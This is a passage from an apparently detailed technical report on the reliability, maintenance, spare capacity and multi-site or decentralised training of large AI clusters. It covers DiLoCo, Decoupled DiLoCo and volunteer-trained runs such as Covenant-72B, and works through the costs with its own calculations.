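These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The Gemini 1.0 figure counts only useful new steps, while the Gemini 2.5 figure counts all the time the chips spent computing, although *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) treats the two as similar measures. Excluding the roughly 4.5 percent of Gemini 2.5's steps that were repeated for debugging lowers its figure to 89 percent. In-memory copies account for only part of ByteDance's result, because the company also greatly improved how it found faults and replaced machines.

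The evidence is weaker for clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Meta's 80 percent figure comes from one short experiment, and the 95 percent that Kim and colleagues report for 131,072 GPUs comes from a simulation of failures that leave the hardware usable.

### Whether failures limit the size of a cluster

Epoch AI concludes that failures will not limit the size of any cluster that someone might build soon. For a model like Llama 3.1, it estimates a limit of 70 million GPUs when checkpoints are saved to durable storage. Keeping copies in memory raises that limit to about 560 million, because each GPU needs only 0.32 seconds to send its 4 GB of checkpoint data to four others.

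A cluster of that size would train a much larger model, so the article also calculates limits for a model that grows with the cluster. The limit is 9 × 10^21 GPUs if the network's total capacity grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, and 94 billion if it grows only with the square root of that number. Both limits are too high because the calculation sizes the model by the cluster's operations per second instead of its total operations over the training run. By that method, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would train a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Corrected for a three-month run, the limits fall to about 10^15 and 34 million GPUs, and even the lower one exceeds the world's total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

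As with checkpoints on disk, recovery time sets a much tighter limit. If every failure stopped the whole cluster for one minute, a cluster of 3 million chips would fail again, on average, just as it finished recovering, and one of 1.5 million would lose half its time. Even the smaller cluster is 15 times the size of the example run. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for present clusters, but with a much smaller margin than its figures suggest. Decoupled DiLoCo, a low-communication method from Google, loosens the limit further by letting replicas train without waiting for one another at every step.

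Fast recovery doesn't require a single site either. Google trained both generations of Gemini in several data centres. A new server needs to get a copy of the lost state over a fast link, and any site with two complete replicas has one. Even a site with only one replica of 1,024 chips has 128 servers that can store copies of each other's state. It would need a copy from another site only if it lost its whole state. Fetching those 12 TB would take four minutes over a 400 Gbit/s link, or 11 days over a 100 Mbit/s internet connection. Recovering from other servers' memory is therefore a good reason to keep each replica in one place, but a weak reason to put all 97 on the same campus.

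## Keeping the hardware working: spares, repairs and updates on one site

When a server really breaks, the run needs a working one to replace it. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the example run could need up to 48 replacements a day, and technicians would have to repair or discard the same number of broken servers. Rahman lists the convenience of doing this work in one place as one reason for large sites. How much this convenience matters depends on what repairs involve and how many spares the operator needs.

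### From a fault to a tested server

If one of the eight GPUs in a server starts producing memory errors, software can take the whole server out of use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters where a monitoring program runs on every server without disturbing the training, and a single failed check stops the scheduler from giving that server new work. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on accelerators early in their service life, describes software that also moves the interrupted job to healthy servers automatically. The run then no longer needs the broken server, so the repair can take hours or days as long as there are spares left.

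When a server fails, the software first reboots it or switches its power off and on, and if neither helps, the operator hands it to the vendor. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of cluster reliability, assumes much the same order, because manual repair is slower and more expensive but succeeds more often. Finding the cause can be harder than fixing it. Vashishtha (2026), a release engineer, writes in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* that a bad cable can look like a software hang, and a dip in power like a failing chip. Meta (2025) also warns that complex networks can lead engineers to blame the wrong part. As a result, some servers return to service still faulty, while others are scrapped unnecessarily.

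Operators have simple rules for servers with recurring problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes clusters with a two-strike policy for each health check. *Guard* (2026) covers servers that are slow but still running, and recommends replacing any that need attention three times in a week.

A repaired server must pass a test before it rejoins the cluster. The test described in *Beam Model Technical Report* takes 2 to 2.5 hours and puts a heavy load on the GPUs, the CPU and the links between them. Such tests often miss slight slowdowns that hold back a large run, according to the abstract on NodeSweep, a monitoring system, in MLSys' *Industry-Track Oral Presentation*. Finding the slow servers cut the variation in speed between runs from 20 percent to 1 percent.

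*SIGMA* reports that removing a faulty machine used to take several days. Operators had to notice the failure and file a ticket, and then a second team, at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, checked the fault by hand and removed the machine. Automation has since cut most of that delay. A slide by Rabinovitsj, in *Resilient AI*, puts repair times at hours for AI training clusters and days for traditional infrastructure.

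Hardware fails most often when it is new, which Epoch AI attributes to manufacturing flaws and installation problems. A weak solder joint or a loose cable tends to fail soon after heavy use begins. Once technicians replace the weak parts, the rest fail at a lower and steadier rate until they start to wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, after the shape of the graph. The example run's failure rate comes from hardware in its steady phase, so a new cluster would probably have a higher one. A site that keeps growing always has some hardware in the early, failure-prone phase.

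### Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is growing in this way. Two years ago the site was a conventional data centre for web traffic. By October 2026, according to Lee and colleagues, it had hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta had trained its Muse models on the completed first phase. Meta plans to expand the site to about a million GPUs, all working in sync.

The GPUs are in traditional data centres, newer ones designed for AI, and structures that Meta can put up quickly. Miles of fibre connect the GPUs so that they work as one machine. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* calls the site a patchwork that includes weatherproof tents and space in other companies' data centres. It estimates the site's capacity at 536,000 H100-equivalents and the power use of its computing equipment at 471 megawatts, and projects that both will roughly double by the third quarter of 2028. Meta's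 *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a layer of switches that extends the network beyond the campus, joining data centres in different regions into large clusters, with 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions.

Prometheus is harder to maintain than a uniform cluster because it has two generations of Nvidia hardware, with a third, Vera Rubin, due soon. In all three, 72 GPUs form one scale-up domain, but in Meta's version of the oldest, the GB200, each domain takes up two racks. Technicians therefore need different parts and procedures for different buildings, and engineers must keep several sets of firmware (the software built into a device) up to date.

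Even so, Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85 percent during pre-training of Muse Wonder, Meta's newest model. Goodput was more than 90 percent in reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. One likely reason is that many GPUs generate answers independently in this phase, so a failure stops fewer of them. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average time between interruptions from about 47,000 GPU-hours to more than 54,000.

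At the earlier rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 28 minutes. To keep lost time below 15 percent, it could lose only about four minutes to each interruption, including repeated work. At the later rate, it would be interrupted every 32 minutes, and at the same four minutes each, it would lose about 13 percent of its time. The lower fault rate therefore saves two percentage points, roughly as much as cutting the time lost to each interruption by half a minute.

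### How many spares a cluster needs

The average number of servers under repair is the number that fail per hour multiplied by the hours each repair takes. Epoch AI assumes a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, with 20 failures an hour and one day per repair:

$$20 \times 24 = 480\ \text{servers}$$

This is 0.4 percent of the cluster (the article prints 0.3). But 480 is the average, so a pool of 480 spares would be too small about half the time. If servers fail independently, about 550 spares would be enough 99.9 percent of the time. For the example run, the average is 48, and about 70 spares would give the same reliability.

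Engineers at Meta recommend a far larger reserve. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, studied a cluster of 73,728 GPUs in four buildings, each with 256 racks of 72 GPUs. They compared designs by how many GPUs' worth of useful training each one delivers:

| Design | Spare GPUs inside each group | Spare groups | Useful training, in GPUs |
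|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 72, all working | none | 8.6% | 59,821 |
| Groups of 72, of which 64 work | 11.1% | 1.4% | 61,134 |
| Groups of 18, all working | none | 2.6% | 49,912 |

The best design leaves eight of the 72 GPUs in every rack idle. Quirk and colleagues do not name Prometheus, but its GPUs are also in groups of 72, and Meta uses their method to design its training clusters. The idle GPUs and the spare racks together make up a reserve of 12.5 percent, about 30 times Epoch AI's figure.

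This gap comes mainly from how much hardware each fault disables. Reliability explains little of it, since Quirk and colleagues also assume one day per repair, and their failure rate of one per 38,000 GPU-hours is not far from Epoch AI's one per 50,000. Epoch AI assumes that each fault disables a server with eight GPUs. But if the software needs all 72 GPUs in a rack, a fault in one tray of two GPUs takes the other 70 out of use as well. Kokolis and colleagues expected Nvidia's GB200 to change the unit of repair from a server to a rack in this way. At Meta's failure rates, about 45 of the 1,024 racks, or 4.4 percent, would then be out of use at any time.

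The next part of the gap comes from daily variation in the number of broken racks. Each building has its own spare racks, and a building that averages 11 broken racks will sometimes have 20. The 8.6 percent in the first row of the table corresponds to 22 spare racks per building, twice the average need.

If every rack has idle GPUs, a spare tray can replace a broken one and the rack stays in use, so each building needs only about four spare racks. This design leaves more GPUs idle in total, but that frees electricity for the others, so they run 3.4 percent faster. Without that gain, the design in which all 72 GPUs work would be better. The 11 percent reserve is therefore partly a way to make the most of a limited power supply, and it is much larger than the share of hardware that is broken, which is about 0.4 percent at the same failure rates.

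Smaller groups need fewer spares, as the last row shows, but they deliver 17 percent less training than full groups of 72 chips, because the fast links across a full group increase training by far more than the extra spares reduce it.

Better software can also reduce the need for spares. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a job in which each replica fills eight racks. If a whole replica has to stop when one of its GPUs fails, the job needs 90 spare racks to avoid pauses. If the damaged replica can keep running with fewer GPUs, the job needs only 16. It needs none if the remaining GPUs in a damaged rack can also draw extra power and run faster to make up for the loss.

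Other published estimates are closer to Meta's than to Epoch AI's. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error data from Delta, an academic supercomputer, to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity. Raising the availability of GPU servers to 99.9 percent would cut that to a quarter as much. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says companies can end up buying 10 to 20 percent extra capacity to reach a given performance, but Google Cloud sells the reliability that is supposed to make this unnecessary.

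Epoch AI suggests using spares for low-priority jobs that the operator can stop at any moment. This would work for whole spare racks, but it would use up the power that Meta's design saves by leaving GPUs idle.

### Updating a cluster while it runs

Software updates can fix many hardware faults, as the firmware fixes at Prometheus show, but only once they are installed on every affected server. Meta (2024) describes more than 30 kinds of maintenance operation and 50 components that need updates. These components include firmware and drivers, the programs a server uses to control its GPUs and network adapters.

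Chips that work in lockstep need matching software. A new version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, may need a new driver on every server in the job. An update can also make some chips slower. On Vashishtha's team, a firmware update lowered each accelerator's power limit to keep full racks within their power budget. Each component passed its tests, but a standard training benchmark ran 5 percent slower. If only one server in a lockstep run had such an update, the whole run could slow down by as much. Mismatched software also makes faults harder to trace, and it can spoil checks that find silent errors by comparing results that should be identical.

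Epoch AI concludes that all servers in a training run must be alike, but Meta allows some differences. Its engineers keep CUDA and the training job's other software identical on every server, since they can restart the job quickly. They let lower-level components differ for a while, because installing those can take hours or require a reboot. Apart from CUDA versions, they rarely find components that cannot work together at all.

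Meta updates its servers in what it calls maintenance trains. A small group of servers leaves the cluster, receives all the updates that are due and returns, and then the next group leaves. The right size for the group is a compromise. Let d be the share of the cluster in each group, T the time for a full round and r the time that training stops at each change of group. A round has 1/d changes, so the share of capacity lost is

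$$d + \frac{r}{T\,d}$$

The total loss is smallest at d = √(r/T). If a round takes two weeks and each change stops the example run for five minutes, the best group size is 1.6 percent of the cluster, or about 200 servers, and the total loss is 3.2 percent. Groups of 10 percent would cause far fewer stops but take more than 10 percent of capacity out of use. The operator can reduce the loss by updating servers while they are out for repair. OpsPlanner, Meta's program for coordinating this work, can ensure that a server is updated before it returns.

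Updates can also cause failures, so operators test them first. Vashishtha's team moves test servers to the new version and back 20 times over four days, because an old version of one component may not work with a new version of another. The update then goes out region by region over two weeks. No two zones of a region receive it on the same day, and the largest zones come last. One rollout stopped automatically after six days because too many servers in a zone had failed to restart properly. Those servers had been stuck before the update reached them, and the team finished the rollout nine days later.

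Updating one zone at a time limits the damage from a bad update. But if a single training run is working in lockstep across all the zones, it spends two weeks with some servers updated and others not.

### How far maintenance favours one site

Maintenance is a reason to group hardware, but a weak reason to put a whole training run on one campus. Dividing the example run equally among ten sites, each with its own pool of spares, would require about 80 more spare servers than a single site, or 0.6 percent of the cluster. Each site would have an average of 4.8 servers under repair, but would need about 15 spares for all ten sites to have enough 99.9 percent of the time. That is about 150 spares in total, compared with 70 on a single site.

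Even this advantage nearly disappears with Meta's preferred design. Eight ninths of the reserve is inside the racks, where each spare can only replace hardware in the same rack, and the remaining ninth belongs to individual buildings. Ten sites with a few hundred racks each could therefore use the same design with about the same share of spares.

Staffing needs are harder to judge, so this is a rough estimate. If each of the 48 daily failures in the example run took a technician two hours, a single site would need about 17 full-time technicians. Ten sites with at least two technicians on duty day and night would need about 84. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, the extra 67 people would cost $13 million a year. Epoch AI's estimate of $17.8 billion for Prometheus implies about $3.3 billion for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the extra wages each year would equal 0.4 percent of the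 construction cost. Even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of several, the extra wages would still be small relative to that cost. The estimate leaves out the power and cooling staff that each site would also need.

Automation further reduces the need for people. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports that only three incidents in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 needed significant manual intervention. That count covers only the work of keeping the job running, and people still had to replace the broken parts.

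Diagnosis and updates depend even less on location. Meta's maintenance system handles a million operations a day across data centres around the world, and one set of test servers can check an update for every region. The company that trains the model doesn't need its own technicians on site either. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith) discusses running large numbers of GPUs in big cloud companies' data centres, and in *SIGMA*, Azure handles the physical repairs.

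The argument is stronger against very small sites. If the example run used 6,250 sites with 16 chips each, every site would have a failure about once in 130 days. Keeping one spare server at each site would increase the hardware by half, so the operator would more likely send a technician. If each visit and repair took three days and the whole site stopped until then, sites would be down 2.3 percent of the time. The loss of computing power would be modest, but about 140 sites would be down at any moment, so lockstep training could never run with all of them. The operator would need a training method that tolerates missing sites, and technicians would have to make 48 trips a day.

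Using one site also has a disadvantage, because a fault in its power supply or cooling can stop the whole run. Suppose that any site, large or small, loses power for one day a year. A run on a single site then loses that day. A run across ten sites has ten such days, and if it needs all its chips in lockstep, it stops on each of them. It does better only if the other nine sites can carry on. Even then, it loses a tenth of its capacity on ten days, which is as much computing as the single site loses. But training never stops completely, and nine sites still hold the current state of the model in memory.

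## Estimating what it costs to split a run between sites

Spares and repairs cost only slightly more on ten large sites than on one, so the cost of splitting a run depends mainly on the links between the sites. Distant sites connected by enough fibre can exchange gradients at every step and train the same model as a single site would. If there is too little fibre, they must exchange results less often and usually need more computation to reach the same quality.

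*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. In multi-site training, which the paper calls "distributed", one organisation coordinates the run, while in decentralised training many parties contribute chips and no central body is in charge. Some cases fall between the two. For example, a single company that joined hundreds of small sites over ordinary internet connections would face the engineering problems of decentralised training but keep full control of the run.

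### Multi-site training over dedicated fibre

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 2025 design for splitting one training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and house 3.7 million GPUs, enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect them.

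The model in this design has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run has 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds per step for the exchange between sites. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, the run would take 5 percent longer, or five extra days.

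Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. At 2 bytes per parameter the gradients come to 144 TB, and a link of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites would carry them in

$$\frac{144 \times 10^{12} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 0.19\ \text{s}$$

which makes about 220 milliseconds in all. Epoch AI prices the fibre and its installation at $290 million and the switches at $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

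This total seems to leave out the transceivers that send light over long distances. Each link needs 7,500 channels of 800 Gbit/s with a transceiver at each end, so the ring would need about 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the whole network but under 2 percent of the cost of the buildings and racks.

The batch size is a less certain assumption. Epoch AI extrapolates it from published experiments, and it is 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. With DeepSeek's batch, each step would have to finish in 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would nearly double the length of the run. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of delay alone would still add 9 percent to the length of the run.

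The example run is much easier to split. Suppose the same 4,800 km ring joins ten sites with 10,000 chips each. Only the sites' summed gradients, 2 TB each way, have to cross each link at every step. One pair of fibres in Epoch AI's design carries 51 Tbit/s, enough to send them in 0.31 seconds. Including the delay, the exchange takes 3.4 percent of a 10-second step, or 1.2 days of a 35-day run.

Fibre would be a larger part of the budget, however, because a trench costs the same whether it holds one pair of fibres or 120. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometre, digging would cost about $250 million, or 8 percent of the $3.3 billion that a cluster of this size costs by the estimate derived from Prometheus. An operator could avoid most of this expense by choosing sites a few hundred kilometres apart or by leasing unused "dark fibre", which Kryś and colleagues say is plentiful in the United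 States.

### What the large companies do

The largest AI companies already train models across multiple data centres to some extent. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5 and Google's of Gemini 1.5, and add that neither company has published how far apart the sites were. Google later split the Gemini 2.5 run, though Epoch AI describes the buildings as close together. In the best public test over a long distance, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart in 2025.

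Companies are now building networks for larger runs of this kind. In *Building Prometheus*, Meta describes capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, well above the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's design. At the lower speed, sending the example run's 2 TB would take one millisecond plus the delay. Microsoft says it wants a network of AI data centres that can train a single model across distant regions of its Azure cloud. The network is to include its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is planned for several gigawatts.

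The main reason to split a run between sites is to get enough electricity. Epoch AI reports that in the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build transmission lines for one very large customer that may go bankrupt. Existing capacity could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres that agreed to reduce their power use for 22 hours a year.

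Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to choose a single campus whenever they can get the power. Using several sites requires more permits, adds network links that can fail and complicates the software. A campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs far more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to turn to multi-site training mainly above 10 gigawatts, with sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Most of these would be larger than the 150-megawatt site in the example run, so splitting a run this way would not hide it.

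### Exchanging results less often

An operator without dedicated fibre can use a low-communication method. The best known is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It divides the chips into groups, each with at least one replica of the model. Within a group, training proceeds in the usual way. Between groups, it works as follows:

1. Every group starts from the same shared parameters.
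2. Each group trains alone for H steps on its own data, normally with the Adam optimiser.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones it started with. The result is called an outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared parameters, and every group starts again from the result.

With M groups, the average is

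$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

where θ_m stands for the parameters of group m after its H steps. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0, and two groups move it to 0.8 and 0.9. The differences are 0.2 and 0.1, and their average is 0.15. Subtracting that average would give 0.85, the mean of the two groups' values. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so it moves further in directions that earlier rounds have already taken. In the 2023 experiments this worked better than plain averaging.

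The outer gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the groups exchange it only once every H steps, so total traffic falls H-fold. Douillard and colleagues used eight groups and H = 500 to train a model with 150 million parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data in the same time, using a batch eight times the normal size. A stronger baseline, ordinary training with normal-sized batches and eight times as many steps, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

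For the example run on ten sites, the savings look like this:

| Exchange between sites | Data per exchange, each way | Time between exchanges | Average rate per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit numbers | 2 TB | 10 seconds | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| Every 30 steps, 16-bit | 2 TB | 5 minutes | 53 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps, 16-bit | 2 TB | 17 minutes | 16 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps, 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 17 minutes | 4 Gbit/s |
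| Every 500 steps, 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 83 minutes | 0.8 Gbit/s |

These averages assume that data flows all the time. In the original DiLoCo, all the data moves at the end of a round while the chips sit idle. With H = 100 and 16-bit numbers, keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time would require finishing each exchange within 53 seconds, which takes about 300 Gbit/s instead of 16.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues removed most of this waiting in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). Their version cuts the model into fragments of several layers and exchanges one fragment at a time on a fixed schedule. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the result into their parameters, which have changed in the meantime. The groups also send outer gradients as 4-bit numbers, with no sign of harm in models with up to billions of parameters. In a simulation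 of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s were enough to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s.

DiLoCo needs extra memory because every group must store the shared parameters and the outer optimiser's momentum. For the example model, that is another 8 TB per group. Ordinary server memory can hold nearly all of it, since the chips need only one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues put the extra chip memory at 2 percent.

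### How much quality a split run loses

When groups train separately, their models diverge, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. The loss of quality depends on the number of groups and the size of the model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with H = 30 in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. The table, recalculated from their results, shows how much higher (+) or lower (−) the prediction error was than in ordinary training.

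| Parameters | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo with one group saves no communication, but it does better than ordinary training. The outer optimiser is therefore an improvement by itself, so comparing a split run with ordinary training understates the damage from splitting. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with four groups does about half a percent worse than with one.

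Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. The table clearly supports this up to 2.4 billion parameters. Their fitted curves imply that four groups would overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, and eight groups at about 10 billion. But when they trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, four groups still did 0.3 percent worse than ordinary training at both sizes. They had tuned the settings less thoroughly for these larger models, which may explain the result. Extrapolating another hundredfold, to the example model, is guesswork.

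A small difference in error can represent a lot of computation, because large models improve slowly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reads the same data as showing that going from one group to eight wastes as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, M groups need

$$1.5^{\log_8 M}$$

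times as much computation as one group. For the example run on the same 100,000 chips, this gives:

| Groups | Computation needed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times | 35 days |
| 2 | 1.1 times | 40 days |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 55 days |
| 97 (one per replica) | 2.4 times | 85 days |
| 10,000 | 6.0 times | 211 days |

The figures for a few groups are probably too high, because the rule ignores the improvement with model size. Those for hundreds or thousands of groups have almost no experimental support. In the 2023 experiments, 64 groups did only slightly better than eight (a perplexity of 14.96 versus 15.02), although they processed eight times as much data. The model was so small that it may have had little left to learn.

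DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, and the best batch size grows with the number of groups. An operator can therefore use more chips at once to recover some of the lost time, but not the lost computation. For a company that can get fibre, ordinary multi-site training is the better choice because it adds 1.2 days rather than DiLoCo's 20.

### Groups that don't wait for one another

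In the versions of DiLoCo described so far, all the groups still have to finish each round together, so if one fails, the others eventually stop and wait. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Each group trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it only from the groups that are available, computes the outer update and sends the result back. The update gives more weight to groups that have processed more text since their last one.

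The model gets worse if the syncer doesn't wait at all for slower groups. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a test with eight groups on two generations of Google's chips, in which the slowest groups were at least 18 percent slower than the fastest. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it waited only for the first group to report, the chips were always busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period brought the score back to 37.0, and the chips were still never idle because the groups kept training during the wait.

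The team then simulated hardware failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year. The table shows the resulting goodput.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, all chips stop at every failure | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| One group that can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 groups | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
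| 16 groups | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives a rule of thumb that M groups achieve the same goodput as a single group with M times fewer chips, because a failure stops only the group it hits. Eight groups totaling 1.2 million chips reach 88 percent goodput, the same as one group with 150,000. With eight groups or more, some part of the system was training at least 99 percent of the time, even with 2.4 million chips.

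One failure per chip-year is almost six times the example run's rate, so the simulated cluster of 150,000 chips has as many failures per hour as a cluster of about 860,000 chips would at the example run's rate. At the size of the example run, the benefit of decoupling depends on how the operator would otherwise recover from failures. If ten groups each saved to disk in six seconds and needed five minutes to restart, goodput would be about 96 percent, compared with 76 percent for a single group. But a lockstep cluster that recovers from in-memory copies and lets its other replicas continue would lose only about 2 percent. Decoupling matters most for clusters of a million chips or for operators whose recovery is slow.

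The models performed about as well as those trained the ordinary way. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, with failures as frequent as on 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 percent on text tests with eight groups and 69.7 percent with ordinary training. The largest models compared had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the example model. The team also had only thousands of chips, so it simulated the failures by shrinking the batch to imitate the loss of many more.

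*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, adds an experiment over real distances. The team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have on the same links. The summary also reports a goodput of 88 percent, compared with 27 percent for ordinary training. The fairer comparison is with 58 percent, because Google's usual systems can already continue with fewer chips.

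Loosely joined groups of chips handle frequent failures as well across several regions as on one campus, so these failures are no longer a reason to put all the chips on one site. Such groups can also use chips that are free only part of the time. In one of the team's tests, the number of groups rose from four to 16 for half of the computation, and the run finished in 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

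### The largest decentralised runs

Decentralised projects use the same methods over slower links and with far fewer chips. The largest finished run appears to be the one that produced Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants over the whole run and at most 20 in any one round. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain-based system paid those whose contributions improved the model.

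Every participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then shared a heavily compressed outer gradient. The compression keeps only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and rounds each of them to 2 bits. With 12 more bits to record its position, each number that remains takes 14 bits, so the average per parameter is

$$\frac{64 \times 14}{4{,}096} \approx 0.22\ \text{bits}$$

or 146 times less than a 32-bit number. Each participant stores what it left out and adds it to the next round, so no part of the update is lost for good. The exchange took 70 seconds, and the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

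Lidin and colleagues give the participants' connections as at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but these speeds don't fit the rest of the paper. Compressed gradients of this kind are hard to add together in transit, so each participant downloads those of all 19 others. That is 37 GB, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. Downloading it in 70 seconds requires more than 4 Gbit/s. The figures were probably meant to be in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times as fast. Covenant-72B therefore shows that training works over good commercial connections, but it is weaker evidence about household ones.

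The resulting model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, judges that the newer model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks somewhat dated in 2026.

Training Covenant-72B took 6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, about 140 times as much, and the example run would take 250 times as much as Covenant-72B. The table compares Covenant-72B with earlier runs by Prime Intellect (INTELLECT-1) and Nous Research (Consilience), and a later one by Macrocosmos (Orion-100B).

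| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP |

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training stopped after two days and used 1/700 as much computation. Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, so the smallest participant's memory limited the model's size. At 16 bytes per parameter, each participant would need more than 80 B200s to hold the example model. For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos instead divided each copy of the model into 16 pipeline stages, each on a single A100 chip, spread over five American data centres (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). Compression shrank the activations sent between stages by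 a factor of 64, and training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place.

With compression that strong, a 100 Mbit/s connection between sites with 16 H100s could carry about 13,000 tokens per second for the example model, instead of the 200 estimated earlier. That is nearly as many as the chips can process. But the test used only 1.1 billion tokens, which is far too few to show whether a model trained this way ends up as good as an ordinary one. The test model was also a tenth of the size of the example model, and the links were about ten times as fast.

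The network behind Covenant-72B may attempt a much bigger run. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) reported that it planned a model with 1 trillion parameters, after Covenant AI, the company that had led the work, left the network. The source is a vendor's blog, and a plan is weak evidence that such a run will succeed.

### Whether decentralised runs will catch up

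Epoch AI considers decentralised training at frontier scale technically feasible but doubts that anyone will assemble enough chips for it this decade. The largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall have grown about fivefold a year. In December 2025, the largest runs overall were about 1,000 times the size of the largest decentralised ones. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

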